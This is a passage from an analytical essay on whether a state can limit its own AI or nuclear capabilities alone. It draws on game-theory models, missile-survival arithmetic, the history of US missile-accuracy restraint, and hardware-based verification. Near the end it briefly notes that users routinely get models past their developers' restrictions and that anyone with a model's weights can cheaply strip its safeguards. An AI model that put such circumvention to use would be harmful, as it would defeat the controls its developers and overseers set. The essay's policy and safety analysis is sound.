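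In the other two games, if B accelerates, A gets 40 − c by being careful and 60 − c by accelerating, so A does better to accelerate however large c is. This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole cost.

Restraint becomes easier in a version where AGI takes time to arrive and countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and c is 10. Both countries can then stay careful if being careful earns at least 1.1 more a year than accelerating alone. With the same payoffs, A would gain by being careful even against an accelerating rival if this earned it at least 2.2 more a year than accelerating too. That might happen if customers paid more for reliable systems.

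An August 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replies to commentators who think that the United States and China can't stop racing even if they want to. In the post's model, neither side gains or loses if neither builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If one side wins the race and controls its system, it gains as much as the other loses. If the winner loses control, both are doomed. If doom is d times as bad as victory is good, the payoffs form a Stag Hunt whenever the chance of doom is above 1/(1 + d). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

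According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement to pause could be stable. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which treats the race as a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt. But neither argument supports pausing alone. In the post's model, a country that pauses while its rival builds does worse than one that builds too, unless doom is certain.

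That changes if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, as the post's author acknowledged in a reply to a reader. Suppose each system built has a separate 20% chance of causing doom, and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If both sides build, the chance of doom is 36% and A's expected payoff is −3.24. If A pauses while B builds, the chance is 20% and A's expected payoff is −2.6, even though A is sure to lose the race. Pausing is best whatever B does, and this holds for any risk per system above 1/d, or about 11%. So whether A should pause alone can depend on whether every system built is dangerous or only the winner's.

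### When pausing alone is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions under which a state gains by pausing alone, even though only the winner's system can be dangerous. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does, its system will be safe. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a disaster for both states. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, and equals 1 if the winner takes everything.

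Suppose the winner does take everything and the two states are equally capable. Under one of the paper's settings for how uncertain the technology is, A's choice looks like this:

| | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| B pauses, A pauses | 50% | 0% |
| B pauses, A races | 82% | 12% |
| B races, A pauses | 18% | 12% |
| B races, A races | 50% | 15% |

Pausing reduces A's chance of winning by 32 percentage points whether B is paused or racing. If B is paused, A's pause removes a 12% chance of disaster, but if B is racing, it lowers the chance of disaster by only 3 points. A disaster therefore has to be much worse to justify pausing alone than to justify pausing when B is paused too.

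The exact conditions for a state to pause are:

If its rival pauses: C ≥ W/(1 − q) × (1 − e^(−b)) × p − 1

If its rival races: C ≥ qW/(1 − q) × (e^b − 1) × p − 1

Here q is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, 0.85 in the paper, and p is the chance that the state would lose if both made the same choice. The advantage from racing is b = (1 − q)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The capability gap Δ affects the result through p, which is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) for the leader and 1 minus that for the follower. The next table uses these formulas, with σ = 0.1 and A either ahead or level, to show how large C must be for each state to pause.

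| A's chance of winning if both choose the same | A pauses if B does | A pauses even if B races | B pauses if A does | B pauses even if A races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the two states are equals, both race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause only if the other does. This is a Stag Hunt, which they call Trust. If C is above 8.9, each state does best by pausing whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

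A clear lead makes one-sided restraint much easier. When A has an 88% chance of winning, it gains by pausing alone once C is above 1.4. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, B exploits the pause by racing, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If C is between 3.6 and 16.4, B races if A races and pauses if A pauses. Since A pauses whatever B does, B pauses too. A one-sided limit is then enough to stop both states without an agreement or threat.

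Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both make pausing easier. For two equal states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2. Reducing W to 0.7 while leaving σ at 0.1 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

The thresholds depend on what governments believe about C, and the model gives both governments the same estimate. If two equal states disagree, with A putting C at 10 and B putting it at 0.5, A will pause and B will race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These signs of concern do not measure C. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, they concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

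The two states may want different things. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, an American pause may have little effect on what China builds.

The result also depends on a paused state still having a chance of winning. Pausing makes disaster less likely only because A might still finish first with a safe system. If B were certain to win once A paused, the chance of disaster would be 15% whether A paused or raced, so A would do better by racing, however large C was.

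### When waiting buys no safety

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models that case. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so gets all of its value, V. Deploying it costs I, it is safe with probability π, and each player loses D if it is not. The player who deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out. Going first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

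Suppose I is 10, π is 80% and D is 100. Each player will try to deploy first if V is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. If D rises to 1,000, the lower value stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without giving either player a reason to wait. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors similarly find that firms may keep racing when the expected value of AGI is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

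This conclusion depends on what B does if A waits. Tan assumes that B deploys at once, with a system exactly as dangerous as A's would have been. Yet in his model AGI becomes safer the longer the players work on safety research. If A's restraint led B to wait as well, π would rise for both and the size of D would matter again. Tan excludes this possibility because he is describing a race already under way, and he takes the rival's acceleration as given. He accepts that a leader could reasonably wait if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy.

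The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the second player got a quarter of the prize, each would wait until V reached 25. If the shares were equal, neither would have a reason to hurry. A could therefore make B less eager to go first by credibly promising to share its winnings.

Fear of catastrophe can even make a player deploy sooner. Suppose A believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and B's only 70%. If D is 100, A estimates that letting B go first would add 10 to the expected loss from catastrophe. This equals A's cost of deploying, so A would rather go first however little AGI was worth. The motive grows with D, and it is a serious problem for one-sided limits, because a developer worried enough about catastrophe to consider holding back may also be the one that least trusts its rivals to deploy safely.

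Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that waits survives as long as nobody strikes. The harm from ruin then counts only against striking first. With the same numbers, the prize would have to be worth 37.5 to justify a first strike if D is 100, and 262.5 if D is 1,000. The more destructive the war would be, the stronger the reason to wait, provided that waiting doesn't give the rival a chance to destroy the waiting side's weapons first.

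## Theory: limits on the ability to strike first

A state deters a surprise attack if enough of its weapons would survive to make the attacker regret it. Strategists call an attack on the enemy's weapons, rather than its cities, a counterforce strike. Analysts can judge a one-sided limit on the ability to launch such a strike by counting the weapons each side would have left after one.

### Counting the survivors

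Suppose B has 500 missiles in separate underground silos, and each of A's warheads has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets. If A sends 500 warheads, one at each silo, 500 × 0.2 = 100 missiles survive on average. If A sends 1,000, two at each silo, 500 × 0.2² = 20 survive on average. If 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter A, A can hold up to 500 warheads without threatening B's ability to retaliate.

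If A had 1,000 warheads, B would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, because it might lose any missile it didn't use. A cap of 500 removes that reason, but it doesn't protect A. Suppose A has 500 missiles with one warhead each, and B's missiles carry two warheads each, as accurate as A's. B can then send two warheads at each of A's silos and leave A with 20 missiles. A would need 723 missiles to have 100 left. But if A fired 723 warheads at B's 500 silos, B would have only 64 missiles left.

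A one-sided limit on A therefore needs a floor as well as a ceiling. The ceiling is the largest force A can have while B can still retaliate, and the floor is the smallest force with which A can still retaliate. Here the floor is 723 missiles and the ceiling is 500, so no number of missiles in silos satisfies both.

A can still solve the problem by changing the kind of missiles it has. If it puts 100 of its 500 missiles on submarines that B can't find, those 100 survive whatever B does. Or A can keep 723 missiles and make them less accurate. If each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo instead of 80%, 103 of B's missiles survive.

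B can also raise A's ceiling by protecting its own missiles better. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives the example of a moderately accurate American missile, which may seriously threaten a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch but probably not one hardened to 2,000.

The arithmetic assumes that warheads fail independently. If a shared guidance fault gives all of A's warheads the same 20% chance of missing together, aiming a second warhead at each silo does not help A, and all 500 of B's missiles survive with a probability of one in five. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, worried about this kind of error. The US Department of Defense's *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine* recounts that the Air Force tested its missiles by firing them west across the Pacific, whereas in a war they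 would fly over the North Pole. Schlesinger joked that the United States could devastate Eniwetok, an island near the test targets, but was much less sure of hitting the Soviet Union.

Analysts also disagree about how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. Leitenberg describes two American camps. Paul Nitze argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its own force, and that the United States would then not dare to retaliate because the Soviet Union could still destroy its cities. Richard Garwin, McGeorge Bundy and others replied that such an attack would fail, and that no Soviet leader could be sure the United States would not retaliate. If Nitze was right, A's floor rises with the size of the force B would have left after attacking. A one-sided limit harms A much less if his critics were right, because a modest number of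 well-hidden missiles would then be enough.

### When disarming goes too far

Intriligator and Brito's model of a missile war, in which a disarming race can end in war, relies on thresholds of this kind. As Kugler and Zagare (1990) explain in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, each side has a level of expected damage above which it will not start a war, and a lower level below which it would still consider one. If both sides can inflict enough damage, they are in the model's "cone of mutual deterrence". If only one can, peace depends on the stronger side's restraint. If neither can, each may gain by attacking first.

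The table applies this idea to the earlier example. Each missile now carries one warhead with an 80% chance of destroying a silo, and each side needs 100 surviving missiles.

| B's missiles | A's floor | A's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 420 | 375 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 600 | 545 | 725 |
| 1,000 | 723 | 1,625 |

If B has 600 missiles, A can safely choose any cap from 545 to 725, but if B has 400, no cap is safe for A. If both sides cut from 600 missiles to 400, each would have 80 surviving missiles instead of 120, and neither would deter the other. If A cuts to 500 while B stays at 600, A would not threaten B, but A would have only 84 surviving missiles and would no longer deter B.

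Lower accuracy makes deeper cuts safe. When both sides have the same number of single-warhead missiles, the smallest safe number is 100 divided by the chance that a missile survives one warhead. That is 200 missiles each at 50% accuracy, 500 at 80% and 1,000 at 90%. Two states that want to disarm might therefore do better to limit accuracy before numbers.

The model is hard to reconcile with the historical record. According to Intriligator and Brito, the United States and the Soviet Union entered the cone around 1974. The model implies that before then there was a dangerous period in which the stronger side could have attacked. Kugler and Zagare accept that the United States may have held back because it was content with the status quo, but they find this harder to believe of the Soviet Union, which did not attack China while China was building its first nuclear weapons. They write that,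 on the model's terms, the most compelling explanation is luck. They prefer a theory in which the danger of a major war comes from a dissatisfied challenger catching up with the dominant power.

The result about disarmament also depends on how the modeller defines deterrence. Thomas Mayer tried other definitions and found that mutual cuts to moderate levels would not make war more likely and might make it less likely, although near-complete disarmament could still be dangerous. In their reply, *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986), Intriligator and Brito accepted that changing the assumptions can change such results dramatically. This dispute weakens the case for any particular minimum level of weapons more than it weakens the case for having a minimum.

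### Giving up attack and keeping defence

In the 1980s, European peace researchers proposed non-offensive defence, a limit that seemed to avoid the conflict between floor and ceiling. A state gives up the forces it would need to invade or strike deep into another country, such as massed tank divisions and long-range bombers. It keeps anti-tank missiles, short-range interceptors and fixed obstacles. Its neighbours have less to fear, yet the state is no easier to invade. It can do this alone, because its safety doesn't depend on the neighbours doing the same.

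The proposal depends on being able to tell weapons that protect a state from weapons that threaten others, a condition Jervis had set out in 1978. If the two can be told apart, a state that only wants security can buy the protective kind and escape the security dilemma. Even then, it may find defence alone too expensive if attacking is much cheaper.

How strongly technology favours defence also matters. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States are best off when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. As the advantage moves towards attack, their welfare falls and then rises again. If attack starts with a large advantage, a modest shift towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off. This result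 concerns technology that both sides share, so it doesn't show what happens when only one gives up attack forces.

Defensive weapons can make it easier for a nuclear-armed state to strike first. Suppose 100 of B's missiles survive A's first strike, but A has interceptors that can stop 80 of them. Only 20 get through, the same number that would have survived if A had instead doubled its warheads to 1,000. That is why, as Kugler and Zagare note, most theorists who favour deterrence by retaliation oppose a full missile defence.

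Accurate warheads also fail the test. A state may want them to destroy an enemy's buried command posts in retaliation, but warheads that can do that can also destroy missile silos. The United States faced this problem when it tried to limit the accuracy of its own missiles.

### American restraint on missile accuracy

In October 1969, Congress released testimony in which General John Ryan, the head of the US Air Force, said that his service was pushing for a "hard target killer", a warhead powerful and accurate enough to destroy a missile silo. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, wrote to President Nixon to ask whether policy had changed. The answers appear in the White House's *Brooke Letter* (1972), a file of memoranda that the government later declassified.

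On 19 December, the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, secretly told the Air Force to put off any such weapon until the outcome of the arms talks with the Soviet Union was clear, because he didn't want to endanger the talks. Ten days later, Nixon assured Brooke that there was no current programme to give missiles with several warheads the ability to destroy hard targets. He wrote that American forces were meant to deter, not to threaten any nation with a first strike. In November 1970 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, went further, saying that the United States was not seeking any weapon that others could reasonably regard as having first-strike potential. The following year, the Defense Department opposed an offer of extra money for improved warheads, arguing that deploying them might give the Soviet Union a reason to strike first.

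There were good reasons for this one-sided limit on a particular kind of capability. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its launchers in silos than the United States did, so it had more to fear from accurate warheads. The United States could accept the limit because its submarines gave it a minimum ability to retaliate. The submarines were almost impossible to find, and their missiles were accurate enough to hit cities but not silos.

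But the limit had large gaps, so it slowed the growth of the threat without stopping it. In his letter, Nixon defended continued research on missiles, even though some methods for getting warheads past defences could also improve accuracy. The United States also kept adding warheads. A 1972 staff paper in the White House file estimated that American missiles could destroy more than half of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles, and that improvements already in the programme would raise this to almost 70% by 1975.

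American war plans also contradicted the assurances. The same paper noted that the nuclear war plan always gave first priority to attacking Soviet missile silos. Leitenberg concludes from declassified records that the military command fully intended to carry out such attacks pre-emptively. A Soviet planner who knew this would have had little reason to trust assurances made in a letter to a senator.

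In the summer of 1972, just after the first arms agreements, Laird asked Congress for $20 million for better warheads without telling the White House. Brooke wrote to Nixon again on 7 August, arguing that the United States could hardly do what it was pressing the Soviet Union not to do. The staff paper estimated the effect of fitting the improvements to 1,000 missiles with three warheads each. Half of the warheads would land within 450 feet of the target, instead of about 970. Of 1,600 Soviet missiles in very hard silos, only 115 would survive an attack with the existing warheads and 35 with larger ones.

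The paper's author doubted that this was worth having. Even with 35 Soviet missiles left, Soviet submarines and bombers could inflict unacceptable damage on American cities. The author also rejected the argument that the United States needed such warheads because the Soviet Union might build them, saying the proper answer was to make American missiles harder to destroy. But the author expected both sides to acquire the capability eventually through ordinary improvements in accuracy.

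The officials handling Brooke's letter were more interested in avoiding a public argument. One wrote that the reply should be "fuzzed up enough to deprive him of an issue". An early draft promised no decisions involving provocative programmes and, in particular, "none of a first strike character". The version sent to the Pentagon for Laird's signature on 30 August left out the words about a first strike (attached to Kennedy, 1972, *Senator Brooke's Letter*).

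Schlesinger openly ended the restraint in January 1974, when he announced that the United States would prepare for limited nuclear strikes on military targets. He approved $77 million for a more powerful warhead, better guidance and related research. According to *Counterforce Ten Years Later*, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter article, he said that work on accuracy had begun several months before. He thought a threat to destroy Soviet cities was no longer believable, because the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return. Senator Thomas McIntyre replied that the new warheads might push Soviet leaders to strike first in a crisis, but the Senate voted 49 to 37 against his attempt to block them.

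The US Department of Defense history reports that by the end of the decade the Air Force had put the new warhead on 300 of its 550 most modern land-based missiles. The new warhead had more than twice the explosive power of the old one, and better guidance had roughly doubled the missiles' accuracy.

Despite American restraint, the Soviet Union built a new generation of missiles with several warheads each, and by the mid-1970s Schlesinger could cite this build-up to win votes. The case does not show that the restraint caused the build-up or that a better-kept limit would have failed. The United States was adding warheads throughout, and nobody knows how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built had the Air Force got its silo-killing warhead in 1970. The case does show that this kind of limit is easy to undo. Undoing it took only a few years and a modest budget, because the missiles were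 already in their silos and the research had never stopped.

### AI and the search for hidden weapons

Submarines and mobile missiles can preserve a minimum ability to retaliate because an attacker can't find them all. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a lead in AI might change this. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then build the means for a disarming strike faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

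*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an analysis by the blogger pimpale, describes what a disarming first strike might require. The attacker would need satellites and other sensors that can find submarines and mobile launchers, as well as more precise missiles and defences against any weapons that survived. The most feasible plan would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from near the victim's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could be ready for such a strike in two to five years.

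There are strong reasons to doubt that a disarming first strike would work, because the attacker has to find almost all of its rival's weapons. If it has an independent 90% chance of finding each of five submarines, it finds all five only 59% of the time. Even at 99% each, it misses at least one about 5% of the time, and one submarine can destroy many cities. Missile defence would have to stop the missiles launched by any that survived. Pimpale calls present systems grossly inadequate, since the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If 20 warheads were incoming and the defender fired two interceptors at each, about four would get through. The proposed solution is a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space, which no country has come close to building.

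AI would also not remove the uncertainties that Leitenberg listed in 1985, including unreliable missiles, warheads destroyed by the explosions of earlier ones, and a victim that launches as soon as it detects the attack. Nobody can rehearse a strike on this scale. Better AI may speed up design, but pimpale concedes that progress would eventually have to wait for physical experiments, and that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

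Historical evidence gives the sceptics less support on submarines. According to pimpale, the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. A secret American study in 1983 also found that, under generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Submarines may therefore give some countries, but not others, a secure minimum deterrent.

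A state that fears a disarming strike may act on that fear even if the strike would fail. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, but he expects much to depend on how confident states are that they could retaliate. The less confident they are, the more likely they are to let AI speed up their warning and launch systems in dangerous ways. He cites a 1983 case in which a Soviet computer system reported an American attack and a watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A state that leads in AI therefore has a selfish reason to leave its rival's retaliatory forces secure, because otherwise the rival may remove people like Petrov from its warning and launch decisions.

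The leader would struggle to cap this ability alone by limiting AI research, because the same systems that design submarine sensors also design civilian electronics. Limiting surveillance would not be much easier, because satellites that track ships or monitor crops may also help to find missile launchers, and a country can't unlearn how to locate a submarine.

Limits on large, specialised hardware look more practical. If A never builds the huge fleet of space interceptors, B's surviving missiles can still get through, even if A has learned where most of B's submarines are. A could also keep its missile submarines far from B's coasts to give B's leaders more time to assess a warning. Both steps leave A's own submarines and missiles intact, so they lower the threat to B without taking A below its floor. However, by forgoing the interceptors, A would give up protection against accidental launches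 and attacks by smaller nuclear states. Pimpale also points out that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as something else, such as a space data centre, so B would have to check more than what A calls an interceptor.

### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that expects its rival's AI to produce weapons that could disarm it might attack the AI before those weapons exist. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Every country knows this and so has a reason not to try. Pimpale also lists cyberattacks, disruption of supply chains and physical attacks on data centres among a threatened country's options.

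Here too, a one-sided limit would have a ceiling and a floor. A must keep its AI below the level at which B would rather attack than wait, and it must stay able to sabotage B's projects if B passes that level. That ability may depend partly on strong AI, so A can't cap its AI's skill in cyberattacks too tightly.

Nuclear deterrence is stable when both sides' weapons are safe from attack, whereas the threat of sabotage deters only while both sides' AI projects remain vulnerable. If A buries its data centres or makes its networks much harder to break into, B may decide to attack before the work is finished. But A also has good reason to protect its networks from criminals and spies, and B can't easily tell whether that is A's motive.

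A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it must sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. B therefore has to judge how close A is to a decisive advantage, probably from incomplete intelligence. If B overestimates A's progress, it may attack a project that A had already decided to cap. A's limit therefore protects its data centres only if B knows about the limit.

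## Theory: how a rival comes to believe in the limit

Announcing a cap may not reassure B, because A would say it was holding back whether or not it was. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this kind of problem informational, meaning that one side knows something about its strength or aims that the other doesn't and has a reason to lie about it.

A cap that A can easily undo creates a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose A is weak now, expects to be strong in five years, and promises not to abuse its strength. Powell argues that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, A is certain to want to break the promise once it is strong. B foresees this and uses its own strength while it still can. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer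 a guarantee to a war but know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

B's ability to see what A is doing helps with both problems. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises his paper with Alexandre Debs, which argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments. If B could see those investments perfectly, A would expect them to provoke a preventive war and so wouldn't make them. By the same reasoning, A's cap can be reversible if B would notice A lifting it in time to respond.

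### What B can learn from A's behaviour

Suppose A is either restrained, meaning it would leave B alone even with a decisive strategic advantage, or ambitious, meaning it would use that advantage to dominate B. Both types would claim to be restrained, so B can learn which type A is only from acts that an ambitious A is less likely to perform than a restrained one.

Suppose B is initially 60% confident that A is restrained. B thinks a restrained A would have a 90% chance of opening its data centres to inspectors, and an ambitious A a 30% chance. In 100 such cases, 54 restrained states and 12 ambitious ones would admit inspectors. B's confidence therefore rises to 54/66, or 82%, if A admits inspectors and falls to 6/34, or 18%, if A refuses. If an ambitious A were just as likely to admit inspectors as a restrained one, B's confidence would stay at 60% either way.

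Whether 82% is enough depends on what B could lose. If B would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated, it does better to wait when the chance of domination is below 20%. At first B puts that chance at 40%, so it would attack. After seeing the inspectors go in, B lowers the chance to 18% and waits. If B had thought an ambitious A would admit inspectors half the time, the chance would have been 27% and B would still have attacked.

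### When an ambitious state copies the signal

These probabilities were assumed, but an ambitious A chooses whether to copy a restrained one. Patell and Guest model that choice as a game in four steps:

1. Chance makes A restrained or ambitious. A knows which, and B knows only the odds.
2. A may promise not to exploit its future advantage, and sets a penalty m that it will pay if it breaks the promise.
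3. B sees the promise and either waits or starts a preventive war, which costs each side c.
4. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and either exploits it or leaves it unused.

If A exploits the advantage, B loses V_B, which is larger than c. An ambitious A gains V_D minus the penalty, while a restrained A gains nothing and still pays the penalty. If A does not exploit the advantage, both sides get zero.

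Let c be 20, V_B 100 and V_D 50. Suppose only a restrained A made the promise. B would then wait if it heard the promise and attack if it didn't. An ambitious A would lose 20 by staying silent but get at least zero by making the promise, because it could always keep its word. It would therefore make the promise too, and B would learn nothing from hearing it. Patell and Guest prove that this game has no separating equilibrium, meaning one in which the two types of A behave differently and so reveal which type they are.

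The promise can still prevent war. If the penalty for breaking it is at least 50, even an ambitious A gains nothing by doing so, and B can safely wait even though it still thinks there is a 40% chance that A is ambitious. If the penalty is only 30, an ambitious A would gain 20 by breaking the promise, so B attacks.

The types can separate if an ambitious A is also afraid to leave its advantage unused, for example because B might later build powerful AI of its own. Let r be what an ambitious A expects to lose that way. The conditions for separation are:

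V_D ≤ m − c and c ≤ r

With a penalty of 80 and r at 30, an ambitious A that made the promise would lose 30 whether it kept it or broke it. It loses only 20 in a war, so it makes no promise and B attacks. B now knows what kind of state it faces, but there is a war whenever A is ambitious.

### Four kinds of cost

The penalty in this game is an example of tying one's hands. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea to Schelling's work in the 1950s. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs, in which a state incurs the cost up front. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal by asking when a state incurs the cost and whether the amount depends on what it does later.

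| Kind of cost | When A pays | Does A's later conduct matter? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A spends $10 billion on making its models obey written rules |
| Instalment | Later | No | A commits itself to ten years of payments for inspectors at its data centres |
| Tied hands | Later | A pays only if it breaks its promise | A's president makes a public promise and would lose votes by breaking it |
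| Reducible | Now | A recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | A places AI chips in another country, which can seize them |

Sunk costs are poor signals of restraint in Patell and Guest's game because an ambitious A gains more from avoiding a preventive war. With the same numbers, a restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an ambitious A would pay up to 70 because it would also gain the chance to dominate B. Any cost high enough to deter an ambitious A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Spending on obedient AI models has another weakness: developers want obedient models anyway, so B can't tell how much of the money is a signal.

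Tied hands can work in the game, but the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be enormous. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a country with a decisive advantage may no longer care.

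Reducible costs don't depend on voters or foreign goodwill. If A's chips sit in a country that A doesn't control, A can use them remotely as long as it behaves. This avoids a problem with depositing money, where A could get the money back and then attack. But a deposit that looks huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A might also take the chips back by force, so their host would have to be ready to destroy them as soon as A attacked anyone.

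In Quek's experiments, high costs of all four kinds made a signal more credible, but among low costs only reducible ones did. His theory concerns threats, where a state recovers its costs by carrying out the threat. A state that puts chips in escrow recovers its costs by not acting, so the result may not apply there.

### Promising not to use a capability and not building it

In Patell and Guest's game, A always gains a decisive advantage unless B attacks first. A cap on A's capability would make A less likely to gain it. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is ambitious, and the cap cuts A's chance of gaining the advantage from 100% to 50%. B's risk of being dominated falls from 40% to 20%, which is just low enough for B to wait, although B has learned nothing about A's intentions. If the cap cut A's chance to 20%, B could wait even if it was sure that A was ambitious.

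Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove an option. One version, effectively a capability limit, guarantees that A's AI systems lack the abilities that could produce a decisive advantage, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. The other version leaves the abilities in place but ensures that the systems refuse to use them against other countries, even when their operator asks.

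A weapon can also have such a guarantee built in. An "active shield" could fire only after an enemy attack, so A couldn't use it to strike first. The weapon would have to recognise an attack reliably, even though A would have reason to make it detect an attack that hadn't happened and B would have reason to make it miss a real one. Patell and Guest think that a weapon that switches itself off outside a fixed area would be easier to trust, because it only has to determine its own location. Either way, A would need to put most of its forces under such limits, or B would worry about the rest.

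Leading and lagging states are likely to want different guarantees. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes a guarantee that one state won't get too far ahead from a narrower guarantee that its AI won't threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A leader would much prefer the narrower one, because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead. But a guarantee against known technologies, such as advanced missile defence, may not cover unforeseen ones, and when those appear the follower may be too weak to demand anything more. The follower therefore has a reason to press for a limit on the lead itself while it still has some leverage.

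### What A would have to prove

Diplomacy is the easiest way to start. Private assurances prove little, because A could give them without meaning them, and B needs to know how A will behave once A has far more power. Regular meetings still have some value because, as Patell and Guest point out, they let A find out whether B believes its promises and renew those promises when A's government changes.

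The United States could also change its own laws to make a surprise attack harder to order, for example by requiring the president to consult Congress first. Such a law would have to be worded to cover autonomous weapons. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week, and an attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition. New rules for AI-derived weapons could backfire by leading rivals to think that such weapons were on the way.

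Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI model should behave. A published document shows what A intends, but B would also need to know that:

- the model reliably follows the specification, although users regularly get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent;
- nobody has since removed the safeguards, which is cheap for anyone with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour);
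- A has no other powerful models, including in secret data centres;
- the model won't help to build a successor without the same safeguards.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee any of these. Guaranteeing the last might create a new danger, because a rule that survives every later generation would make it harder for developers to change an AI system's goals if they turn out to be wrong. Even a model that refuses to design weapons may do research that people can turn into weapons without its help.

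Hardware could provide stronger evidence. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each AI chip sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. This processor could prove to B that A hasn't trained a model above a certain size, or it could block such training. Proof alone leaves the cap reversible, because A can stop providing it at any time. A chip that blocks the training would keep blocking it even if someone smuggled the chip to a secret site.

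B would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in a chip's physical defences might be even harder to find. They suggest, among other remedies, giving every chip two checking processors, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their results differ.

B would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance falls to under 10% with 100 compromised devices and to 0.1% with one. The tests are therefore better at preventing a large secret training project than at preventing the theft of a powerful model, which may require only one compromised device.

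Finally, B would have to be confident that A had no large stock of ordinary chips elsewhere. That requires a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for anything missing from it. According to Patell and Guest, the hardware may still take several years to develop.

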